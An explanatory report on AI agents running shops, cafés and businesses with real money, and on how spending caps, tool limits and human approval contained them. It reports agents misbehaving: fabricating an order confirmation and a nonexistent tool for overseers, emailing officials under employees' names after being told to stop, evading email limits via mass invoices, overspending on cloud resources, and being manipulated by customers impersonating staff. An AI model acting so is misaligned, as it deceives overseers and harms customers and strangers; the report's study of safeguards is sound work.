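# Safeguards and failures of containment when AI agents handle real money

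## What were these deployments, and what could the agents do with money?

Since early 2025, a few organisations have let AI agents run small businesses and charity campaigns with real money. An agent here is a language model that runs for a long time and acts through tools such as email, web browsing or price setting. Its operator is the organisation that sets it up, pays its bills and can stop it. Two prominent operators are Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, and AI Digest. Andon Labs has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop and a café, starting with Project Vend, a joint experiment with the AI company Anthropic. AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents pursue goals such as charity fundraising while the public watches. AI Digest is a project of the US charity Sage, according to its *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*.

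Most of the businesses lost money at some point, and customers persuaded several agents to agree to absurd deals. The operators therefore relied on safeguards, which are measures that prevent, limit or undo harm from an agent's actions. Much of that effort went into containment, which means keeping the effects of those actions within bounds the operator chose. The known budgets are modest, from $1,000 to about $100,000 per business, which is part of why operators were willing to let agents handle real money.

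### From a simulated shop to a real one

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation released by Andon Labs in February 2025 in which a model runs a vending machine. According to The Decoder, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and over about 2,000 interactions has to order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the takings. When it emails a wholesaler, another language model writes the reply. How much the simulated customers buy depends on the price, day of the week, season and weather. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end.

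*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the first phase, explains the use of real money by saying that a small office shop is a good preliminary test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in Latent Space's 2026 interview *Reality* that they choose projects partly by asking what would be fun. They took almost the same code as Vending-Bench, replaced the simulated parts and had a first version in about three days.

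The deployment differed from the founders' simulation. They had expected an agent that would study sales figures and pick better snacks. They had not designed a way for customers to place orders, but customers did so anyway over the messaging platform Slack, and the founders learned most from the strange requests. Backlund describes humans as "out of distribution", meaning unlike the cases a system has encountered before. The simulated customers responded to price and weather, and could not plead for a discount or pretend to be somebody's boss.

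The real customers were also unusual. Petersson and Backlund feared that vandals would wreck a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic for space, and Anthropic's staff tried to make the agent misbehave. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) acknowledges that placing machines in AI companies may sacrifice some realism. An ordinary shop would face fewer attempts at trickery per day, but it might also face professional thieves, who were not among these customers.

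### The deployments in order

Phase one of Project Vend ran for about a month in spring 2025 at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, managed a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

For phase two, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) attributes much of the improvement to better scaffolding, meaning the software, tools, notes and prompts built around a model so that it can do a job. Claudius gained a customer database, a web browser and two AI colleagues: a "CEO" called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius. The phases have no sharp boundary because the two companies kept changing the set-up.

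By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. They ran on six models, had more than 500 users and had made more than $14,000 in sales. The seven probably include Anthropic's machines, since some of the agents in the *Safety Report* trade as "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its shop. Andon Labs also ran oversight agents, AI models that read the other agents' messages and reported trouble.

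After Anthropic's staff grew bored of provoking Claudius, the company installed a machine in the Wall Street Journal newsroom for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away items including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

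The AI Village has been running since April 2025. Several models from competing companies each have a computer, share chat rooms and work on a goal that AI Digest sets, while members of the public watch and offer advice. The project has no shop, and money comes in as donations to charity. The main hazard is therefore solicitation, an unrequested appeal for money, work, publicity or attention, which can reach people who have never heard of the project.

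In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna's budget was $100,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Blooloop reports that Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Luna also chose the human staff, although Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Fortune (2026).

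A café in Stockholm followed on 18 April 2026. Its agent, Mona, handles ordering, finances and supplier contracts, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000 (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026).

The newest deployment is a competition, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which models invent their own businesses and try to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours, and that all fifteen lost money. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a browser and email, and the rules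 allowed no human help.

### How an agent sells something

An Anthropic employee asked Claudius whether it could stock Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. Claudius searched the web and quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Completing a sale still required a price, an order, a delivery and a payment, and Claudius controlled only some of these.

Claudius set the shop's prices, both in conversation and on the checkout system. In phase one it responded to high demand this way only once, raising the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. To order stock, it wrote an email to a wholesaler, but the email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs staff then brought the goods to the office and charged the shop by the hour for their labour. Customers paid at the iPad or through Venmo, a payment app.

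In phase two, Claudius could now create payment links, so it could collect a customer's money before anyone bought the item. It could also see what each item in stock had cost. People still made the purchases and carried the goods. On Andon Labs' office machines, they also handled refunds by hand. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge and whether to agree to a customer's request.

### Hard limits and instructions

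Anthropic began its phase-one prompt by telling the model, called Claudius, that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit, then warned it: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Although worded as a fact about the business, this safeguard was an instruction, a rule written in the agent's prompt that works only if the agent follows it. To stay above zero, Claudius had to track its balance in notes it wrote for itself, work out how an order would change that balance, and put solvency ahead of the customer's request. The prompt also gave the storage space, about 30 of each product, and asked the model not to order far more than that, but the wording could not stop it from doing so.

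The list of tools set a hard limit, meaning one enforced outside the model. Claudius could search the web, write messages, keep notes and change prices, but it had no tool for paying anyone. Even if a customer convinced Claudius that a purchase was urgent and already authorised, it could not pay. Anthropic does not mention this gap in its first account. In the second, it says that it "still" had not given Claudius a payment interface, so that the agent would always check with a human before buying.

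Hard limits can be narrow. Without a payment tool, Claudius could not spend cash on a foolish purchase by itself, but it could still sell a tungsten cube below cost or give one away.

Two other safeguards, approval steps and spending caps, can be built as either hard limits or instructions. An approval step requires a person to agree before an action, such as a purchase or an email, takes effect. If the agent has no other route to the action, it has to wait, and the protection then depends on how closely the person looks. If it does have another route, the approval step is only a request that it ask first. A spending cap is the most money an agent can pay out, set by its balance, its card or a limit per order. The cap is a hard limit if the bank declines payments above it, but an instruction if it appears only in the prompt, however firmly worded.

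MMM-Bench limited its agents through both external controls and written rules. The bank controlled the money in each account. The rules banned cold outreach (unrequested messages to potential customers), but every business had a working email account. Unless Andon Labs filtered outgoing mail, that ban depended entirely on the models following it.

### Who controlled what

Any operator can cut off a model it pays for, so the last column of the table records who ran the agent, who stepped in, or who claimed the power to step in. "Not stated" means the operator's own account omits the point. A dash means the point is not established.

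| Deployment | Who held the money | Who made the payment | Who could contact outsiders | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | A Venmo account took customers' payments; owner not stated | Andon Labs, as wholesaler | Not the agent by email: its tool sent no real mail | Andon Labs built and ran the software |
| Project Vend, phase two | Not stated | A person at first; by 2026 the agents could buy on Amazon | Not stated | The project's overseers, who overruled the agent at least once |
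| Andon Labs' office machines, 2025 | Not stated | A person, for the final purchase and for refunds | The agents drafted emails, subject to human review | Andon Labs, which threatened one agent with shutdown |
| Wall Street Journal machine | — | — | — | Anthropic handed control to the reporters |
| AI Village | The charity, according to the 2026 campaign's own description | Donors | The agents; from April 2026 they had a tool for requesting approval of unsolicited outreach | AI Digest, which sets the goals and tools |
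| Andon Market | Andon Labs supplied the budget and a corporate card | Luna, with the card | Luna, by phone and email | — |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs supplied the budget; account holder — | Mona placed the orders; means of payment — | Mona | Andon Labs, which said it would have intervened over low pay |
| MMM-Bench | A bank account for each business | The agents, by debit card | The agents, by email, under a ban on cold outreach | — |

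The evidence for some of these entries is thin. The AI Village row draws on a summary of the 2026 fundraiser that AI Digest had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write, with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. The café entry on stopping the agent comes from a remark by Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* She said that Mona set a good salary, and "if she hadn't, we would have stepped in". This shows that Andon Labs was willing to overrule the agent on wages, but not that any software would have blocked a bad contract before a worker signed it.

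Luna, the agent at Andon Market, writes in a post titled *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most daily decisions, including inventory orders, without human input and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. Luna's corporate card makes this believable. But agents running Andon Labs' vending machines invented a purchasing tool and a pricing department when people questioned them, so Luna's description of its own supervision can't replace a log.

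The payments column shows the largest change. In 2025, every purchase by the vending agents went through a person. In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents a credit card at the shop and debit cards in MMM-Bench, and the agents running the older machines also began buying things directly. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash had recently ordered Claudius not to buy something on Amazon because Seymour would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the purchase had gone through. Backlund mentions no human approval at any stage.

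## How was spending limited, and what did the limits leave open?

Once agents could pay for things themselves, spending caps were the main protection for the operator's money. Operators gave an agent a fixed starting balance, limited the size of each order, issued a card tied to a small account, collected the customer's payment before ordering, or kept each business's money in a separate account. These measures limit the cash an agent can lose but not what it can promise. One vending agent promised goods worth almost half a million dollars when it had about $1,000 in its account.

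### Balances, order limits and cards

In phase one of Project Vend, the starting balance was only an instruction, and the warning about bankruptcy did not prevent bad purchases. According to Anthropic, the shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell at a loss.

The starting balance at the Wall Street Journal seems to have been no firmer a limit. The agent there began with $1,000, according to Futurism. Joanna Stern, the reporter who stocked the machine, wrote that the agent was "more than $1,000 in the red" after a run of free goods, in an article that To Vima republished. That could mean it had lost more than $1,000 or that its balance was more than $1,000 below zero. Either way, it had apparently lost more than it started with, and someone else presumably covered the difference.

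The balance of a bank account is a firmer limit, because customers can't talk the bank out of enforcing it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each had an unlocked computer, a checking account with $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. If the bank allows no overdraft, an agent's payments fail once it has spent the $300 and whatever it has earned.

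A debit card applies the same limit at the checkout, and a prepaid card limits spending to the sum loaded onto it. A credit card is looser, since the holder borrows up to the card company's limit and the operator pays later. By itself, Luna's corporate credit card at Andon Market would limit spending only to the card's limit, regardless of how much of the shop's budget remained.

The Wall Street Journal machine also had a limit per order. Futurism reports that a person approved purchases at first, and that the agent could later place orders of up to $80 on its own. Such a limit is enforced only if the ordering software rejects anything larger. It also does not restrict the number of orders, so the agent could exceed its starting balance with thirteen orders of $80, which come to $1,040. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, which costs several times $80, so either a person approved that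 purchase or the limit failed.

Collecting payment first protects a shop from customers who order something odd and then refuse to pay for it. Anthropic gave Claudius payment links partly for this reason, but Claudius still had to choose to use them before ordering, so the protection, like an instruction, depended on Claudius following it. Collecting payment first also fails when the price is too low. If the shop charges $1 for a tungsten cube, it loses nearly the whole cost of the cube even when the customer pays in advance.

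Separate accounts keep one business's failure from draining the others. In MMM-Bench, each of the fifteen businesses had its own $1,000 account, which limited the total cash at risk to $15,000. These limits hold as long as the agents cannot move money between accounts and the operator does not top up an empty one.

### Half a million dollars of promises

Andon Labs' 2025 safety report describes a vending agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, that launched a "Happy Hour" to increase sales. Everything cost $1, including expensive special orders that the shop did not have in stock.

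One customer, whom Andon Labs calls Mark, saw nothing in stock worth buying and asked for credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, then offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a harmless sale. Ben told it to recalculate, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

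The agent then let Ben pay the $1,000 from the new credit. After another $13 of Happy Hour orders, Ben had $48,987 of credit left. Andon Labs counts the deal as a direct loss of $49,000, although the shop had not yet paid any cash for it. The shop owed Ben goods, and their cost to the shop depended on what Ben chose and what the agent charged. At Happy Hour prices, the credit would have bought 48,987 items of any kind.

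A third customer, Adam, asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes and added the truck for $1 to an order that already included three tungsten cubes at $1 each and a $10 bundle, bringing the total to $14.

After someone questioned whether Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue, and put its account balance at about $1,001. The agent's figures are hard to reconcile. It described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although it had let Ben pay with credit. Andon Labs does not say whether the cash arrived.

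The shop could afford about one five-hundredth of what it had promised, according to the agent's figures. A hard cap on cash would have prevented the purchases, since the account could not have paid for a Cybertruck. But the agent could still have accepted the orders, and each order gave a customer reason to expect the goods or a refund.

The agent asked Andon Labs whether it should revise pending orders to avoid insolvency, and eventually cancelled those it had taken during Happy Hour. Andon Labs does not say what happened to Ben's credit. Cancelling was easy partly because the shop had not yet delivered the expensive goods, and partly because the customers worked in offices where people often tried to fool the agent for fun. Andon Labs does not mention any customer who insisted on delivery. Customers who had paid a real price and made plans around a delivery might have been less willing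 to accept a cancellation.

Refunds raise a similar problem, because they cost cash but a limit on purchases does not cover them. When an agent on the office machines promised a refund, a person had to either pay it or break the promise. In phase two of Project Vend, the number of discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent. But Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which, Anthropic notes, meant giving up the revenue entirely.

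Some contracts commit a shop to a cost that isn't fixed in advance. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher. Every extra ten cents a pound would have cost the shop $40, and the contract set no maximum. The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

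Agents can also bill other people. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sold checks of software code. After email services restricted its mass mailings, it sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. It chose invoices because the payment company Stripe would email them to the recipients. An agent running on Grok 4.5 used the same workaround to send another $81 of invoices. The $300 in each account did not limit the billing, because invoices request payment rather than spend money. Bottleneck Labs halted the runs after learning of complaints, and voided the invoices.

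### Could a customer enforce such a promise?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's incorrect advice about fares. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. The airline refused because its policy, explained on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

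Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not support operators who blame an agent for a false statement.

However, the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than treating the chatbot's answer as a contract. The airline had carelessly given out false information, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. His reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to trust one part of an airline's website less than another. Somebody who expected to buy a Cybertruck for $1 from an office vending machine would struggle to show that their reliance was reasonable.

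The tribunal's remedy was meant to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement. On that basis, Adam could probably ask for the $1 back, but not for a truck. The tribunal did not address whether such a sale would hold up as a contract.

More believable mistakes carry more legal risk. For a time in phase one, Claudius told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up. A customer who trusted this ordinary payment instruction could have lost money, a situation much closer to Moffatt's. A spending cap would not have prevented the loss, because the shop would not have spent anything.

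The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149) has limited weight as a precedent. In a message to a mailing list, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but takes it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline never produced the contract terms it cited in its defence. Courts in California or Sweden, where Andon Labs runs businesses, would apply their own law.

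### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

MMM-Bench set a firm limit on cash but gave agents a good deal of freedom in how to spend it. Faisal reports that each agent also had web hosting and could create sub-agents to share the work. Besides banning cold outreach, the rules required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses ranged from funeral programmes to energy-code reports for builders.

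Andon Labs lists the result of every business. Added up, they give the losses below, and the averages match those that Faisal reports.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 | $311 |
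| All fifteen businesses | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $183 | $503 |

The businesses lost about 18% of their $15,000. They spent more than they lost, because customers' payments offset part of the spending. If profit here means revenue minus spending, the agents paid out about $3,570. The business with the largest loss, Claude's Same Day Funeral Programs, took in about $338 and lost $503, so it must have spent about $840.

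Advertising explains much of this. All twelve sales came through Google Ads, which the agents had to pay for whether or not anyone bought anything. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Faisal attributes Claude's second place behind Astra to heavy advertising.

No business ran out of money, so the cap was probably not what kept losses down. Astra's caution clearly played a part. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule very literally. Andon Labs said Astra won by calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs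 attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. A more optimistic model with the same card might have spent far more.

Gemini was less careful. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. It still lost only about a quarter of its money.

The short run also helped limit spending. Same Day Funeral Programs lost about $157 a day, and at that rate its remaining $497 would have lasted just over three more days. The cap would have stopped it within a week of launch.

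The balance may also have reduced spending without blocking any payment, because an agent with $1,000 can plan its advertising around that sum. Andon Labs gave every business the same amount, so the results do not distinguish this effect from general caution. Running the same models with $10,000 each would show whether a larger balance leads them to spend more.

Bottleneck Labs' agents also left most of their money unspent, starting with $2,100 between them and ending with $1,740.20. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. But the agent that sent 50 unwanted invoices was one of them, so low spending is not good evidence that an agent is behaving well.

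### Bills that arrive afterwards

In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the bank balances limited the agents' purchases but not the cost of running the models, which the operator paid separately. That cost was about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent from their accounts and more than the accounts held at the start. Andon Labs did not publish the cost of running the models in MMM-Bench, and the benchmark's results exclude it.

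Many computing services charge customers after use, so there may be no prepaid balance to run out. Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, told Fortune (2026) about an agent that ran up a bill of about $1,000 in one weekend. Jenkins learned how much it had used when the invoice came.

A larger bill followed an attempt to map DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account from inside the network. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, saying that its user wanted an index of the network. The user had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and the key would expire the following week.

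InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains how the cost grew. The key gave the agent full access to the AWS account. The agent decided it needed five powerful servers, load balancers and other services to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough. The agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system.

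The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Lan Tian, a member of the network who did not have to pay the bill, gives the same original sum. Lan Tian's account also describes wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, so other people may have added to the bill on purpose.

AWS lets customers set budgets, but these would have been little help because both the budget alerts and the automatic responses to them rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. An agent that spends thousands of dollars in a day can finish before the first alert. InfoQ describes the same delay in a case where attackers stole a small agency's AWS keys and ran up $14,000 in a day by using Claude models. The agency's normal bill was $10 to $15 a month.

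Limits on what the agent could do would have worked better. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account rules that block expensive types of server. AWS refuses such requests immediately, without relying on billing data. But the rules don't limit the number of cheap servers, so an agent could still run up a large bill by starting many of them.

InfoQ also recommends a separate AWS account for each agent, so the operator can set strict rules without disrupting other work. It suggests alerts that go off when an agent launches a server or creates a new system from a template, since AWS logs these actions within minutes. Such alerts could have caught the duplicates early if a person or another program had been ready to stop the agent. According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have chosen the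 $5 server, but the account would still have had no spending limit.

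## What did human approval of purchases and emails stop?

For most of 2025, a person had to approve any stock purchase or supplier email by Andon Labs' vending agents. This stopped an agent from ordering MacBooks that it had promised to sell for $5 each. It also stopped an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to a vending machine business. It did not stop the purchase of a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal, and it could not prevent mistakes that involved no purchase or email, such as a contract that US law bans and a job offer below the minimum wage. Those two plans ended only because employees happened to read the conversations and objected.

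### How the approval step worked

Anthropic explains that in phase one of Project Vend, every order Claudius emailed to a wholesaler went to Andon Labs instead. Someone there could read the order and decide whether to supply the goods.

The email tool also prevented Claudius from contacting outsiders, because no real company or public office would receive anything it wrote. Earlier, in Andon Labs' original Vending-Bench simulation, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to shut down its business, saw the $2 daily fee still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Petersson told Latent Space that the agent's messages became more frantic when the FBI did not reply. With a working email account, the same agent could have bothered real investigators.

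Claudius could not access the shop's money either. Backlund explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded shortly before the August 2025 safety report, that the agent's bank account was only an entry in Andon Labs' database. Customers' card payments raised the balance the agent could see, but a person had to spend the actual money.

In phase two, Claudius could compare prices and delivery times online by itself, but a person still completed each purchase. Agents on Andon Labs' office machines could draft emails to real organisations, but a person reviewed the emails before they were sent.

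The podcast's host asked where the founders would put human review if they could choose only one or two places. Backlund picked outgoing email first, because the agents used it to order from suppliers. Backlund would also check the deals an agent was trying to make, because the models were bad at saving money for later. One agent on a real machine tried to buy five items at about $500 each. The software returned an error because the account held only about $1,600, so the agent bought three and had about $100 left. The balance limit blocked the full order but didn't stop the agent from spending nearly all its money. A person reviewing the order could have asked whether the shop needed any of the items.

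### The MacBooks and the MIT email

The MacBook incident began with a flaw in the software that connected the agents to Slack. It showed them only each user's name, so an agent could not distinguish between two people with the same name. Some customers noticed this, copied an Andon Labs employee's profile, and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. According to Andon Labs, nobody placed an order, because a person still had to complete the final purchasing step.

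The copied profile could fool the agent, but the staff who made the purchases could check with the real employee. The price was also an obvious warning sign. Andon Labs admits that it could easily have prevented the incident with better foresight, for example by giving the agent more than a name to identify people by. But human approval worked even though nobody had foreseen this trick, which is its main advantage over a rule written to block a known trick.

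A customer who asked for a smaller discount might have succeeded. If someone had used the copied profile to get $10 off a $60 item, the order would have looked ordinary, and the approver would have had little reason to ask who had authorised the discount.

The MIT email started with a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to find new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to the partnership office of MIT's computer science laboratory. It introduced "Vendings and Stuff" as a business services company with a client, asked about licensing terms, and said it was ready to move quickly. The email failed human review, so MIT never received it.

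Petersson told the story on The Cognitive Revolution as an example of an agent making a fool of itself. In that version, the agent tells MIT that it is restocking its vending machine and has $1 million to spend. The draft that Andon Labs published mentions neither the machine nor the budget and reads like a normal business enquiry. Someone at MIT would therefore have been more likely to reply and spend time on a client who did not exist. The agent signed as "Operations Agent", which a reader could easily take for a human job title.

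A spending cap would not have stopped this email, since it cost nothing to send. Without review, a similar message can go out before anyone at the operator knows about it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that in 2026 Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, emailed the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees. Mona reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster, and it did this again under another employee's name after being told to stop.

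### Purchases that people approved anyway

The Wall Street Journal's PlayStation is the clearest case of approval failing. A fuller copy of Stern's article, *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025), shows that Stern had to approve purchases by the first version of the agent. That version bought the PlayStation, the live fish and several bottles of wine, before the second version introduced the $80 limit on orders. Stern presumably approved all three purchases, and the agent then gave everything away.

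Stern was writing an article about what the agent would do, and refusing its strangest ideas would have spoiled the experiment. The newsroom kept the fish but later returned the PlayStation, probably recovering most of its cost.

Andon Labs had a similar reason to say yes. Backlund described the company's staff as "very lenient" about purchases, but said they would refuse something like a $6,000 10-inch titanium cube requested by an agent that a customer had thoroughly manipulated. During phase one, Andon Labs also supplied the metal cubes that caused the shop's steepest loss. Petersson said the company tries to automate every part of a business, and the parts that fail show how far away full automation is. An approver who corrected every bad decision would hide those failures.

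A shopkeeper spending their own money would probably refuse more orders than Stern or Andon Labs did. But the people running these experiments found the orders interesting and had a reason to read them, while someone approving the hundredth order of crisps that week might not look as closely. Andon Labs' safety report gives no count of how many orders its staff approved or refused, so it is hard to know how approval would work in an ordinary shop.

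Approvers also need to know what the agent has promised the customer. In phase two, some Anthropic staff tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. If Claudius had agreed and asked someone to buy a bar at the market price, the purchase itself would have looked normal. The loss would have come from the resale price, which the approver would have seen only by reading the conversation or checking the customer's payment.

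### Mistakes that colleagues happened to notice

An approver who checked only purchases would have missed the onion contract, because the customer would buy the onions directly and the shop would never order any. An approver might have noticed the deal in January if the price had risen and the shop owed the customer money, but by then the agents would already have made the contract, which was the part the law prohibited.

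Neither Claudius nor Seymour saw a problem, and Seymour called the price lock "Brilliant!" Seymour cancelled the plan only because another employee happened to know about the Onion Futures Act, which banned the deal. Many approvers would not have known about the law either. Showing them the contract would have helped only if they had thought to check whether it was legal.

The second mistake began when a member of Anthropic's education team reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what they had stolen so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to find out who they were. It then asked the employee who had reported the thefts to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee pointed this out and added that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

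Claudius backed down, saying the job would need the CEO's approval anyway. The CEO was Seymour, another AI agent built on the same model. Seymour approved Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. There is little reason to think it would have been stricter about a job offer, or that it knew the minimum wage.

In both cases the agent made a commitment in a chat message, and chat messages didn't need human approval. The employees who objected were reading their company's Slack, where people followed the agents partly for entertainment. If Claudius had made the same offers in private messages, probably nobody else would have read them in time.

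Operators could require a person to approve every message, but customers would then have to wait even to learn the price of a drink. Andon Labs had begun experimenting with an alternative, in which a more trusted AI model edited an agent's replies, and sometimes blocked them, before customers saw them. Operators could also tell customers that contracts and job offers count only once a named person has confirmed them. The agent could still make a bad offer, but customers would have less reason to rely on it.

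### Delay, workload and false information

The time spent checking a small order can cost more than the mistake it might prevent. If a check takes two minutes and the approver earns $30 an hour, each check costs $1. That could be most of the profit on a can of soda, but it is little to pay to prevent a mistaken order for a MacBook, so it makes sense to review large orders and let small ones through. Backlund said that Andon Labs was always involved in big purchases.

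Requiring approval also means that an agent has to wait when the people are busy. In one Andon Labs deployment, two agents handled daily operations and a third acted as their CEO. Andon Labs' staff paid refunds by hand, and when customers asked for them, the staff did not respond for some time. The CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, noted that a task was blocked and that it had heard nothing for more than 30 minutes. It called the situation an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS" and declared the business annihilated.

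The agent wrote many similar passages during what Andon Labs calls a "perceived crisis", and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. Andon Labs had seen agents' language become more extreme as they talked to themselves and to other models. In the worst cases, the imagined urgency stopped them from using their tools efficiently. This agent had plenty of time to talk to itself while its request went unanswered.

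The approval step still worked because the agent could not pay the refunds itself. Andon Labs also found that no agent took power-seeking actions to match this style of language. The harm was wasted work and a longer wait for the customers. Posting a standing message about when staff would next be available, or pausing the agent until someone replied, might have prevented some of it.

Approvers also have trouble judging an order when the agent is their main source of information about it. Agents told customers that orders were on the way before contacting a supplier. When Andon Labs confronted one agent about an order it had not placed and asked for the confirmation, the agent emailed itself a fake one and forwarded it to the company. Another agent falsely claimed to have a tool that would fill an Amazon cart and leave a person to click the final button.

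In both cases the agent gave false information to the people meant to check its work. An approver who had believed in the Amazon tool might have assumed that the quantity, price and address were already correct. A useful check therefore relies on sources the agent can't write to, such as the retailer's own page, the payment records and the customer's actual Slack account. Checking these takes longer than reading the agent's summary.

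### What the agent did not know

Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the phase-one setup were "somewhat deceptive", giving the example that Claudius was told it was using email when it was using Slack. Claudius also did not know that the wholesaler was pretend.

Hiding the arrangement made the test more realistic. If Claudius had known that its orders and emails went only to the experimenters, it might have treated the shop as a game and revealed less about how it would treat real suppliers. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they once added a line to the Vending-Bench prompt saying that the agent was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody. The agent then behaved even worse.

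Claudius did not know that its email tool could not reach other companies, which may also have made this limit harder to get around. When it tried a couple of times to replace Andon Labs with another company, it had no reason to look for another way to make contact.

The secrecy also caused misunderstandings. Backlund sent Claudius short messages, as people normally do on Slack, but Claudius expected formal business correspondence. It found the replies unprofessional and announced that it was ending its agreement with Andon Labs. The false description of the setup probably contributed to this quarrel, since brief replies are less surprising on Slack than in business emails. The quarrel continued into the episode in which Claudius claimed to be human. Anthropic does not know what triggered that episode, so the false description is only a possible cause.

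Claudius could not know that its wholesaler and its restocking service were the same small company, so it could not plan around how busy the company's staff were. The arrangement also limited what Andon Labs could learn about how Claudius would handle a real wholesaler, which might send the wrong goods or overcharge.

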